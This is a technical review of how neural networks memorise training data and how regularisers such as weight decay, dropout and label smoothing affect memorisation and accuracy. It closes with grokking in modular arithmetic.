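A correct prediction adds 1 to the sum and a wrong one subtracts 1, so the bracket equals twice the best accuracy minus 1. A family that can reach 75% on any coin-flip labels has a complexity of 0.5. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every member of the family then satisfies

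test error ≤ training error + complexity(*H*) + 3 · √(log(2/*δ*)/(2*m*))

With 50,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If a family of models has a complexity of 0.1, a model from it with no training errors would therefore have a test error of at most 11.8%.

Random-label accuracy only approximates this quantity. It uses the member that gradient descent finds instead of the maximum over all members, one draw of labels instead of the average over many, and thousands of labels instead of two. More importantly, the bound requires a family chosen independently of the data, but here the features come from training on the same images. The theory therefore gives a reason to measure random-label accuracy, but a given accuracy does not guarantee anything about test error.

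Becker and colleagues checked the approximation on WideResNets of different widths. For each width, they compared the added layer's accuracy on random labels with that of a whole network trained on random labels, and found a correlation of 0.93. A high correlation is not surprising, because both accuracies rise with width until they reach 100%, and it does not show that regularisers would affect both accuracies similarly.

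### The frozen-network check

The added layer trains alongside the network, so its low accuracy in early epochs might only mean that it has had little time to learn. To rule this out, Becker and colleagues saved a copy of the ImageNet network after every epoch, froze each copy, and trained a new layer on it. Every new layer started from the same weights and had the same random labels. Accuracy was still low for the early epochs, and the new layer could not fit the labels at all on the untrained network.

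The untrained case matters because the added layer has about 77 million weights of its own, nearly as many as the transformer. That is more than enough to store the labels, but the layer can do so only after training has made the images easy to tell apart.

Of the separate output layers after each of the 12 transformer blocks, the first recovered almost none of the labels, and deeper ones recovered more. The first block's activations still contain most of the detail in each image, so random-label accuracy measures how easily a single layer can use that information to identify the image, not how much of it is present.

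### Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing compared

Becker and colleagues varied each regulariser on both architectures. For the transformer, they also replaced 10% of the ImageNet labels with wrong ones to compare random-label accuracy with accuracy on the mislabelled images. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so the last column below gives the range of test accuracy suggested by the plots' scales.

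| Method | Strengths tried, WideResNet on CIFAR-100 | Strengths tried, transformer on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels | Approximate test accuracy on ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 60 |
| Weight decay | 0, and 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0, and 0.01 to 10 | 56 to 64 |
| Label smoothing | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 60 to 65 |

All three methods lowered random-label accuracy on both architectures. On ImageNet, random-label accuracy roughly tracked training accuracy on the mislabelled images. Weight decay had the clearest effect, driving both figures close to 0%.

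The weight decay values for the two networks are on different scales because the WideResNet used gradient descent with momentum and a peak learning rate of 0.5, while the transformer used AdamW and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The product of learning rate and weight decay reached 0.0005 for the WideResNet and 0.01 for the transformer.

A rough calculation suggests why strong weight decay removes what a network learns from a single image. In batches of 1,024, one epoch of ImageNet takes about 1,250 steps, and AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − *ηλ* at each step. At the peak learning rate, an image's contribution to the weights shrinks to 88% after one epoch with the default decay of 0.1, to 29% with a decay of 1, and to less than 0.001% with a decay of 10. Patterns that many images share are reinforced at almost every step, but a detail of one image is reinforced only once per epoch. The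 effect weakens late in training, when the learning rate is low.

With label smoothing, the drop in random-label accuracy suggests that the tight clusters in Müller and colleagues' projections reflect less memorisation in the penultimate layer rather than more. Earlier layers could still memorise, but accuracy on mislabelled images also fell, so smoothing is unlikely to be only hiding memorisation from the added layer.

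The three methods cannot be ranked from these experiments, which did not compare them at the same test accuracy. A regulariser can lower random-label accuracy by stopping the network from learning anything. Heavy dropout seems to have done something like this on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell almost to zero. A fair comparison would tune each method to the same test accuracy, say 62%, and then compare how many random and wrong labels the networks had memorised. Arpit and colleagues' comparison, in which dropout did best, came closer to this but covered only one small convolutional network.

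It is also unclear which transformer the wrong-label experiments used. The model is ViT-S/32 in the main text but ViT-B/32, which has about four times as many weights, in the captions. The captions are probably right, because the paper describes the set-up as the same as in another experiment, which used ViT-B/32. The difference matters because a smaller network would memorise less even without a regulariser.

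### A penalty on recoverable labels

Becker and colleagues then turned the measure into a regulariser of their own. It adds to the network's loss a penalty that grows with the probability *p* that the added layer gives to an image's random label:

penalty = −*λ* · log(1 − *p*)

At *λ* = 1, the penalty is near 0 when *p* is near 0, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 at *p* = 0.99. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but that version would reward the network for making the labels recoverable, which contradicts the paper's description. The penalty's gradient updates only the layers below the two output layers. The added layer is still trained to predict the random labels, while the layers below learn features that make this harder.

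On ImageNet, the penalty could reduce random-label accuracy to chance. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% at the best strength, *λ* = 10,000, while training accuracy fell. Ten added layers, each with its own set of random labels, raised test accuracy to 69.2%.

Two checks support the claim that the penalty reduces memorisation in the final features. When Becker and colleagues drew new random labels in every epoch, so that there was nothing to memorise, the penalty no longer improved test accuracy. They also froze a network trained with the penalty and trained a new layer on it to predict the same random labels. The new layer recovered 14.65% of the labels, compared with about 70% when the network had been trained without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the accuracy of an attack that guesses from the network's outputs whether an image was in the training set, from 64.27% to 62.27%,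 where 50% is chance.

On CIFAR-100, the penalty again lowered random-label accuracy to chance, and the WideResNet still fitted more than 99.9% of its training labels, but test accuracy fell even at small strengths. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, so the difference from ImageNet seems to be due to the data set, not the architecture.

Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, tested an earlier version of the method, with a different penalty, on the same WideResNet. They found that the penalty acted partly like a higher learning rate and partly like label smoothing. It raised test accuracy when there was little or no smoothing, but steadily lowered it when smoothing was already at its best value of 0.3. Label smoothing also lowers random-label accuracy on this network, yet smoothing alone raised test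 accuracy on CIFAR-100 by more than four points. A regulariser's effect on test accuracy therefore seems to depend as much on how it reduces memorisation as on how far it reduces it.

### Memorisation moves to earlier layers

Becker and Risse had warned that a penalty on one layer might move memorisation elsewhere, where their added layer could not detect it. The later experiments confirmed this. Penalising the last of the transformer's 12 blocks sharply reduced random-label accuracy in that block and also reduced it in blocks 10 and 11, but raised it in blocks 2 to 6.

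Output layers for the true classes, attached after each block, also became more accurate in the earlier blocks. Those after blocks 10 and 11 had higher test accuracy than the one after block 12. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network avoids the penalty by converting details of individual images into class information earlier, so that fewer of those details remain by the last block.

Penalising all 12 blocks at once prevented the shift and lowered random-label accuracy everywhere, but test accuracy did not improve. If the 1.5-point gain had come only from less memorisation across the whole network, this version should have helped at least as much. Becker and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too harsh, because early layers may need to extract image details even when those details do not lead to memorisation. Some memorisation also remained inside the last four blocks, between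 the points where the penalty applied.

Penalising only block 8 raised test accuracy about as much as penalising the last block. Random-label accuracy fell almost to zero at block 8 but recovered in later blocks. Those blocks receive only block 8's output, so the details that identify each image must have passed through block 8 in a form that the added layer could not use. Near-zero random-label accuracy at one layer therefore does not show that the network has discarded what it memorised.

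Where networks store labels also depends on the training method. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* describes networks trained on entirely random labels with data augmentation. Only their very last layers memorised the labels, and the earlier layers learned features that a nearest-neighbour classifier could use. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa for 50 epochs to sort questions by topic and found the most memorisation at layer 7 of 12. Their penalty on the last layer reduced memorisation in every layer but did not improve test accuracy.

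### The sampling hypothesis and duplicate images

The same penalty helps on ImageNet but harms on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues propose that its effect depends on how well the training data cover each class. A network that cannot memorise single images has to rely on features that images of a class share. With enough images, these features define the class, and the network loses only its fit to outliers and mislabelled images. With too few, the shared features may be coincidental.

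Suppose a training set has 30 photos of kayaks, and 27 of the kayaks are red. A network that cannot memorise individual photos may rely on redness and then fail on a new photo of a blue kayak. A network that memorised the three exceptions might recognise the blue kayak because it resembles one of them. With 1,300 photos, the kayaks would vary more in colour, and shape would be the more reliable shared feature.

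Several experiments fit this hypothesis:

- When Becker and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on between 5% and 100% of ImageNet, smaller subsets led to more memorisation, but the penalty improved test accuracy only on large ones. If memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped most on the small subsets.
- On ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with deliberately unequal class sizes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Larger classes sometimes improved and sometimes did not.
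- With up to 40% wrong labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially. At 10%, it lowered training accuracy on the mislabelled images, while accuracy on the correctly labelled ones stayed high.

The ImageNet-LT result agrees with Feldman's long-tail argument. But that experiment tested only one penalty strength against no penalty, ten times the best strength for full ImageNet, so a milder penalty might not have harmed the small classes. Class size alone does not determine whether the penalty does harm, because it also did harm on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, far above 80. Label smoothing improved results on CIFAR-100, so reducing memorisation need not hurt on a data set of that size.

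Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 comes from near-duplicate images shared by its training and test sets, which reward memorisation that would not help on new photos. Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicated test images with new ones. The penalty still did harm there, but less than on CIFAR-100.

### The dispute over the memorisation score

Random-label accuracy and the memorisation score seem to measure different things. Becker and colleagues averaged each CIFAR-100 image's random-label accuracy over 50 training runs and found a correlation of 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores, so either measure explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise does not explain the low correlation, because separate estimates of an image's random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9. Memorisation scores also clustered at two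 levels, whereas random-label accuracies roughly followed a bell curve.

Becker and colleagues conclude that the memorisation score really measures generalisation. Networks fit nearly all their training images, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a network can classify an image it hasn't trained on, which makes the image a validation set of one. The researchers add that the score reflects how unusual an image is, so two near-identical photos both score low even if a network has memorised them.

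Other work supports this description of what the score tracks. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) measures how well the training set geometrically surrounds each CIFAR-100 image, and finds that well-surrounded images tend to have low memorisation scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses substitutes for the score that take less compute and measure how quickly and reliably a network learns an example. It cites earlier evidence that these substitutes correlate strongly with the score. *APEX* (2026) notes that high scores concentrate on atypical or hard-to-learn examples, and warns against treating atypical and noisy examples as the same.

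Feldman and Zhang would accept much of this but not the conclusion. They state that an image's score is typically one minus the network's accuracy on that image when trained without it. They argue that a network can fit a label it could not predict from the other images only by memorising it. On this view, a network memorises an image if it generalises poorly to the image without training on it and fits it perfectly after training on it. The near-identical photos are a borderline case, because the network learned their label from a pattern that two images share.

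Another reply is that the network never trains on the random labels, so a high random-label accuracy shows that its features distinguish an image from others, not that it stored the image's true label. A network might distinguish images it has never trained on just as well. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studies memorisation in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and argues that a measure of memorisation needs a reference model trained without the example. Otherwise a high value may only mean that the example is easy.

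Random-label accuracy lacks such a reference. The frozen-network check compares a trained network with an untrained one, not with one trained on other images. The paper does not report a control that gives random labels to held-out images and trains a new output layer on their features, using as many images as in the original test. If the new layer recovered those labels equally well, random-label accuracy would measure how finely a network separates images in general. If it recovered far fewer, the difference would be evidence of memorisation.

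Becker and colleagues also take the low correlation as support for their view that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly linked, but the correlation would be just as low if the two measures captured different properties of an image. The measures' disagreement on individual images does not undermine the comparison of regularisers, which uses averages over whole networks. Across networks, random-label accuracy and accuracy on mislabelled images fell together as regularisation increased, and a mislabelled image that a network fits would also have a high memorisation score.

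## Regularisers compared on ImageNet and CIFAR accuracy

Most comparisons of regularisers measure only accuracy on new examples, not memorisation. In an unusually careful one, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with plain cross-entropy and with eight alternatives, including label smoothing and dropout before the last layer. They chose the settings and number of epochs for each using 50,046 held-out training images, then retrained eight networks with each on the full training set. They used ImageNet's official validation set as a test set and reported accuracy on it. Every network had the same mild weight decay and random crops, so even the plain cross-entropy networks were regularised.

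### A smaller gap is not the aim

The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the nine methods. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error penalises the squared distance between the logits and fixed targets.

| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 93.61 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 146 |
| Label smoothing | 93.62 | 77.6 | 16.0 | 180 |
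| Dropout | 92.25 | 77.5 | 14.8 | 172 |
| Stronger L2 penalty on the last layer | 91.62 | 77.7 | 13.9 | 168 |
| Sigmoid loss | 93.22 | 77.9 | 15.3 | 166 |
| Squared error | 91.65 | 77.2 | 14.5 | 196 |

Label smoothing raised validation accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 300 of the 50,000 images, and left training accuracy unchanged. Dropout raised validation accuracy almost as much but lowered training accuracy by 1.4 points. Label smoothing did not lower training accuracy partly because its best epoch came later, which gave the network more time to fit the training set. But when Kornblith and colleagues plotted validation accuracy against training accuracy over whole runs, the regularised networks had higher validation accuracy at any given training accuracy.

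As in adversarial training, a smaller generalisation gap does not mean a better method. Squared error has a smaller gap than the sigmoid loss, but its validation accuracy is 0.7 points lower.

Loss ranks the regularisers differently from accuracy. In a separate set of networks, validation loss was 0.981 for plain cross-entropy, 0.971 for dropout and 0.947 for label smoothing. After temperature scaling it was 0.917, 0.905 and 0.941, so label smoothing went from best to worst of the three. Its advantage on raw loss came from limiting confidence. The rescaled loss suggests that smoothing also made the probabilities less informative, although it improved accuracy.

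### Better ImageNet accuracy, less reusable features

Developers often reuse an ImageNet network for another task by freezing it and training a new linear classifier on its penultimate layer. Kornblith and colleagues did this for eight other image data sets, and the features from networks trained with plain cross-entropy worked best on most of them. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on three of these data sets, and the average accuracy over all eight when they fine-tuned the whole network instead.

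| Pretraining method | Class separation | CIFAR-100 | Car models | Pet breeds | Fine-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.349 | 76.9 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 75.2 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 75.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Stronger L2 penalty on the last layer | 0.572 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Class separation measures how tightly the photos of a class cluster in the penultimate layer:

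*R*² = 1 − (average distance within a class)/(average distance overall)

Class separation, *R*², is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between photos of the same class to the average distance between any two photos. The distance between two photos is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. For example, average distances of 0.26 within a class and 0.40 overall give an *R*² of 0.35, about the value for plain cross-entropy. Every alternative raised *R*². Across the methods, the rank correlation between *R*² and average accuracy on the other data sets was −0.93, so methods that separated the classes more tended to be less accurate on those data sets.

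The likely reason is that tight clusters lose the differences between examples of the same class, and a classifier of car models needs those differences. Müller and colleagues found this loss with label smoothing. Pet breeds are the exception because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe such features as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the training images. This is a looser use of "overfitted", since accuracy on new ImageNet photos went up.

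Fine-tuning removed the differences. The choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network, which fine-tuning changes most. The disadvantage therefore affects developers who keep the network frozen.

The later paper *MaxSup* also found that label smoothing raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy but lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) deliberately uses label smoothing to make the classes collapse into tight clusters near the output, and adds a separate penalty that prevents this in the earlier layers, which other tasks will reuse.

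### Why the gains do not add up

Label smoothing and dropout each added about half a point, but the gains did not add up when the two were combined. On the held-out training images, where accuracies were higher, plain cross-entropy reached 79.9%, smoothing 80.4%, dropout 80.3%, and the best combination of the two 80.4%. Other pairs of last-layer methods gave no meaningful gain either, which suggests that these methods work in similar ways.

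Data augmentation added to the gains from changing the loss. AutoAugment, a learned set of image alterations, raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% with plain cross-entropy and from 77.9% to 78.5% with the sigmoid loss. Mixup raised accuracy to 78.0% and 78.5% respectively. It helped the sigmoid network less, possibly because it blends labels as well as images and so overlaps with methods that restrain the output. Augmentation raised accuracy without changing class separation much.

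In *Uses and Abuses of the Cross-Entropy Loss*, Gordon-Rodriguez, Pleiss and colleagues (2020) tested the overlap more systematically by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with every combination of batch normalisation, weight decay and dropout, each with and without label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images, averaged over ten networks.

| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Dropout | No smoothing | Smoothing |
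|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| No | No | Yes | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| No | Yes | No | 88.8 | 88.7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.5 | 89.1 |

Each regulariser on its own improved the bare network's accuracy: batch normalisation by 2.7 points, weight decay by 2.0, and dropout and smoothing by 0.2 each. The network with all four reached 89.1%, slightly less than with batch normalisation alone. It would have reached 91.9% if the gains had added up.

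Weight decay shows the dependence most clearly, raising accuracy by 2.0 points without batch normalisation and by 0.1 with it. Runs with weight decay and no batch normalisation had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but over ten runs the 2.0-point gain is still well outside the noise. The small gain with batch normalisation fits the earlier finding that weight decay acts on normalised layers mainly through the effective learning rate, although that effect raised accuracy in other experiments.

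An ablation can support opposite conclusions about the same regulariser, depending on the baseline network. Adding weight decay gives a large accuracy gain on a bare network but almost none on a normalised one.

Recent comparisons show the same dependence on what is already present:

- *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) started from a CIFAR-10 recipe that already had label smoothing of 0.1. Raising it to 0.2 or 0.3 lowered accuracy, and adding dropout of 0.1 to 0.3 made only a marginal difference.
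- *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tested a method that smooths the label more when augmentation has altered the image more. It helped when one kind of alteration dominated, but the advantage vanished with a varied mixture.

A regulariser's effect depends on its strength as well as on the other regularisers used with it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small network on 40 CIFAR-10 photos of cats and 40 of trucks. Validation accuracy was 80.6% with augmentation, 77.9% with dropout and 75.9% with a weight decay of 0.01, which was below the unregularised network. Weight decay lowered training accuracy from 100% to 94.6%, so it had the smallest gap between training and validation accuracy of the three methods, despite having the lowest validation accuracy.

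*Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) also found mixed results in a broader test. It compared nine regularisers on five image data sets, using convolutional networks, and on five tabular ones, using plain fully connected networks. It tuned each regulariser separately and trained 15 networks per setting. Batch normalisation significantly improved the F1 score over no regulariser on three data sets, dropout on two and an L2 penalty on one. Dropout's gains were small and came on tabular data, such as a rise from 0.911 to 0.925 on a liver disease data set. On CIFAR-10, dropout cut the score from 0.740 to 0.477.

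That collapse is probably due as much to the tuning as to dropout itself. The search chose rates of up to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, although it could apparently set a layer's rate to zero. It minimised the loss rather than maximising the F1 score, and the best settings for each can differ.

### Vision transformers: data, size and training time

Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, so they depend more on data or on regularisation. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, measured the trade-off. They trained transformers of four sizes, from 6 million to 307 million weights, along with some hybrids that had convolutional layers at the input. Each had 28 settings:

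- no dropout, or dropout of 0.1 together with stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random during training, of up to 0.1;
- seven strengths of augmentation, from none to strong;
- weight decay of 0.1 or 0.03.

The experiments used ImageNet and ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images and 21,000 classes, so 30 epochs on ImageNet-21k take about as much compute as 300 on ImageNet.

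On ImageNet, almost every kind of augmentation or regularisation improved accuracy. On ImageNet-21k with 30 epochs of training, almost all of them reduced accuracy, except in the largest models. With 300 epochs they helped more of the models but still hurt the small ones. A model that sees each image only 30 times has little chance to memorise it, and a small model may never fit the data well, so making the task harder only slows their learning.

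Augmentation helped in far more cases than dropout combined with stochastic depth. Steiner and colleagues compared each model's best result with dropout and stochastic depth to its best result without them, and on ImageNet-21k the result with them was almost always worse. Because they switched the two on together, the experiment does not show which one caused the harm.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of augmentation and regularisation. ViT-B/32, the model that Becker and colleagues used to measure memorisation, reached 41.6% on ImageNet-21k with neither, 43.5% with a heavy setting and 47.7% with the best one. The best models trained on ImageNet roughly matched the same models trained on ten times as much data without augmentation or regularisation. But even with its best setting, the largest transformer, with 307 million weights, reached only 75.7% on ImageNet, against 79.8% for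 one with 86 million.

Memorisation also distorted the choice between settings. Steiner and colleagues first took their validation images from ImageNet's training set, which ImageNet-21k contains, so their large models had trained on the images used to evaluate them. When they chose checkpoints on independently collected photos instead, the largest model's accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 85.6% to 87.1%. Selecting on leaked images favours models that have memorised them, so a useful regulariser can look harmful.

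Current recipes follow much of this advice. *ViT-5* (2026) trains on ImageNet with strong augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05, without dropout or label smoothing. It increases the stochastic depth rate with model size, from 0.05 to 0.35. It adds label smoothing of 0.1 only during fine-tuning, where augmentation is simpler.

Weight decay remains useful in transformers, but within a narrower range of strengths. In *AlphaDecay* (2025), the smallest standard vision transformer reached 65.1% on ImageNet without decay, 66.4% with a decay of 0.000001 and 67.0% with 0.000005. Using a separate decay strength for each part of the network raised accuracy to 67.7%. These decay values are far smaller than ViT-5's 0.05, probably because the two papers define decay differently. In preliminary experiments, *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found a small vision transformer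 much more sensitive to weight decay than convolutional networks. Too much decay quickly lowered both training and validation accuracy.

### Tuned combinations on tabular data

Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, found that combining regularisers can be worthwhile despite their overlap, at least for data in rows and columns, such as bank records. They used a fixed network of nine fully connected layers with 512 units each, and searched for the best combination from 13 regularisers on each of 40 data sets. The 13 included weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and mixup, but not label smoothing. They also tuned each regulariser alone.

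They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The medians below come from their results for each data set.

| Method | Data sets better / worse / equal, against the plain network | Median change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 25 / 14 / 1 | +0.2 |
| Dropout alone | 30 / 8 / 2 | +0.8 |
| Tuned combination | 35 / 5 / 0 | +2.7 |

The combination also beat the decision-tree method XGBoost on 26 data sets and lost to it on 12. The search usually picked at least one method from each of several families, such as augmentation, averaging and changes to the network's structure. That may explain the contrast with Kornblith and colleagues, who combined only methods that act at the output. No single method appeared in the best combination for every data set.

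Results vary widely between data sets. On card payments, 0.17% of which were fraudulent, the plain network and the one with dropout each scored 50%, the same as giving every payment the same answer. Weight decay alone raised the score to 92.3%. On a heart-rhythm data set with 452 rows, the combination raised accuracy from 38.0% to 61.5%, while weight decay alone lowered it to 35.8%. But the rarest class there has about two examples, so one prediction can move the score by several points. Kadra and colleagues used a single split of each data set, so the medians are more reliable than any single result.

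Tuned combinations of regularisers now have stronger competitors. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) compared models on 29 data sets from the public benchmark that supplied 31 of Kadra and colleagues' 40. A plain fully connected network averaged 80.2% accuracy. AutoGluon, which combines many tuned models, reached 85.6%. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, reached 85.7%, and further pretraining on real tables raised this to 86.2%. TabPFN averaged about 3 seconds per data set, while AutoGluon averaged more than two and a half hours. The comparison did not include a network with a tuned combination of regularisers, so it is unclear how much of the roughly six-point gap such tuning would close.

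### Changes in accuracy by architecture

Each change below is relative to the same network without the listed regulariser. The ResNet-50 and Inception v3 baselines already include weight decay and random crops, and researchers tuned the settings for the other rows with varying thoroughness, so the changes are comparable only within a study.

| Architecture | Data | Regulariser | Change, points | Study |
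|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Label smoothing | +0.6 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Dropout | +0.5 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Mixup | +1.0 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | Label smoothing | +0.2 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | Dropout | +0.4 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Convolutional, no batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | +2.0 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
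| Convolutional, no batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Dropout | +0.2 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Convolutional, no batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | +0.2 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Convolutional, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | +0.1 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Convolutional, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Dropout | −0.1 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
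| Convolutional, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | −0.1 | Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21k | Heavy augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth | +1.9 | Steiner and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21k | Best of the 28 settings | +6.1 | Steiner and colleagues |
| Smallest vision transformer | ImageNet | Weight decay of 0.000005 | +1.9 | *AlphaDecay* |
| Fully connected, 9 layers | 40 tabular sets | Weight decay | +0.2 (median) | Kadra and colleagues |
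| Fully connected, 9 layers | 40 tabular sets | Dropout | +0.8 (median) | Kadra and colleagues |
| Fully connected, 9 layers | 40 tabular sets | Tuned combination | +2.7 (median) | Kadra and colleagues |

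## Grokking and double descent: overfitting that later reverses

Stopping at the first rise in validation error makes sense only if the error will not fall again. It does fall again in two groups of experiments, sometimes after a thousand times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data. In grokking, a network fits its training set early and generalises much later. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets larger or trains for longer.

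### Late generalisation in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Numbers wrap round after 96 in this arithmetic, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, and trained on a random half of the division table's 9,312 entries.

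Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%, until roughly step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. At the batch size of 512 used in most of the experiments, that is about 110 epochs to fit the training set and 110,000 to generalise. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

This delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, the median time to generalise rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of the table removed from the training set, when that set held between 25% and 30% of the table. Removing five points would therefore make generalisation take five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together.

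Power and colleagues used the permutation task to compare interventions, giving each 100,000 steps. They tried a weight decay of 1, dropout of 0.1, noise in the weights or updates, full-batch training and different learning rates. Every method reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Weight decay helped generalisation most, more than halving the data needed compared with most other methods. Noise also helped, and generalisation required a learning rate within a tenfold range. They plotted the dropout result but gave no figures for it, tried only one dropout strength, and did not test label smoothing.

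Weight decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less than decay towards zero, so a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit. The division run described above used no weight decay because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin.

### The circuit-efficiency account

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, which are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. One circuit stores the training examples and the other computes the rule.

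1. Once the network has fitted every training example, cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits up and weight decay holds them back, as described earlier.
2. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.
3. The memorising circuit forms quickly. Training accuracy reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low.
4. The rule-computing circuit forms slowly but is more efficient. Shifting weight norm to it lowers the penalty without worsening the fit.
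5. The memorising circuit weakens until its wrong answers on new inputs no longer dominate, and test accuracy jumps.

For example, suppose the memorising circuit and the rule-based circuit can each give the correct answer a logit that exceeds the combined score of the others by 10, so that the cross-entropy is about 0.00005 with either one. If the memorising circuit needs a squared weight norm of 400 and the rule-based circuit needs 100, a penalty of 0.0005 times the squared norm adds 0.20 to the loss for the first and 0.05 for the second. Switching to the rule-based circuit therefore lowers the total loss by 0.15, while fitting the training data better can lower it by at most 0.00005.

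The rule is more efficient only when there is enough data. The memorising circuit needs extra weight to store each new training example, while the rule already covers it. Below some critical number of examples, memorising needs less weight than the rule does. Varma and colleagues confirmed this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

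The account also predicted an effect nobody had reported, that a network which had already generalised would go back to memorising if it then trained on a subset below the critical size. It did, and its test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. This happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory requires, because changing the strength affects both circuits alike. Near the critical size, the two circuits should sometimes coexist. In 200 runs trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, at least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy.

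These predictions are good evidence for the account when training uses weight decay. The account doesn't explain why training without weight decay would favour the more efficient circuit, yet Power and colleagues' division run generalised without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does.

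### Weight norms and rounding errors

An older explanation of grokking is based on the total weight norm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found that training loss is low at any sufficiently large norm, but test loss is low only within a limited range of norms. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set long before weight decay brings the norm into that range. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

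Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on how grokking relates to the weight norm. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) examined 14 runs with a clear delay before generalisation. In all of them the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, and runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) produced grokking without weight decay while the norm rose continuously, and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) found checkpoints with almost identical norms and very different test accuracies. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, although it may determine how soon grokking happens when weight decay is on. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests this effect on timing by holding the norm at fixed levels during training.

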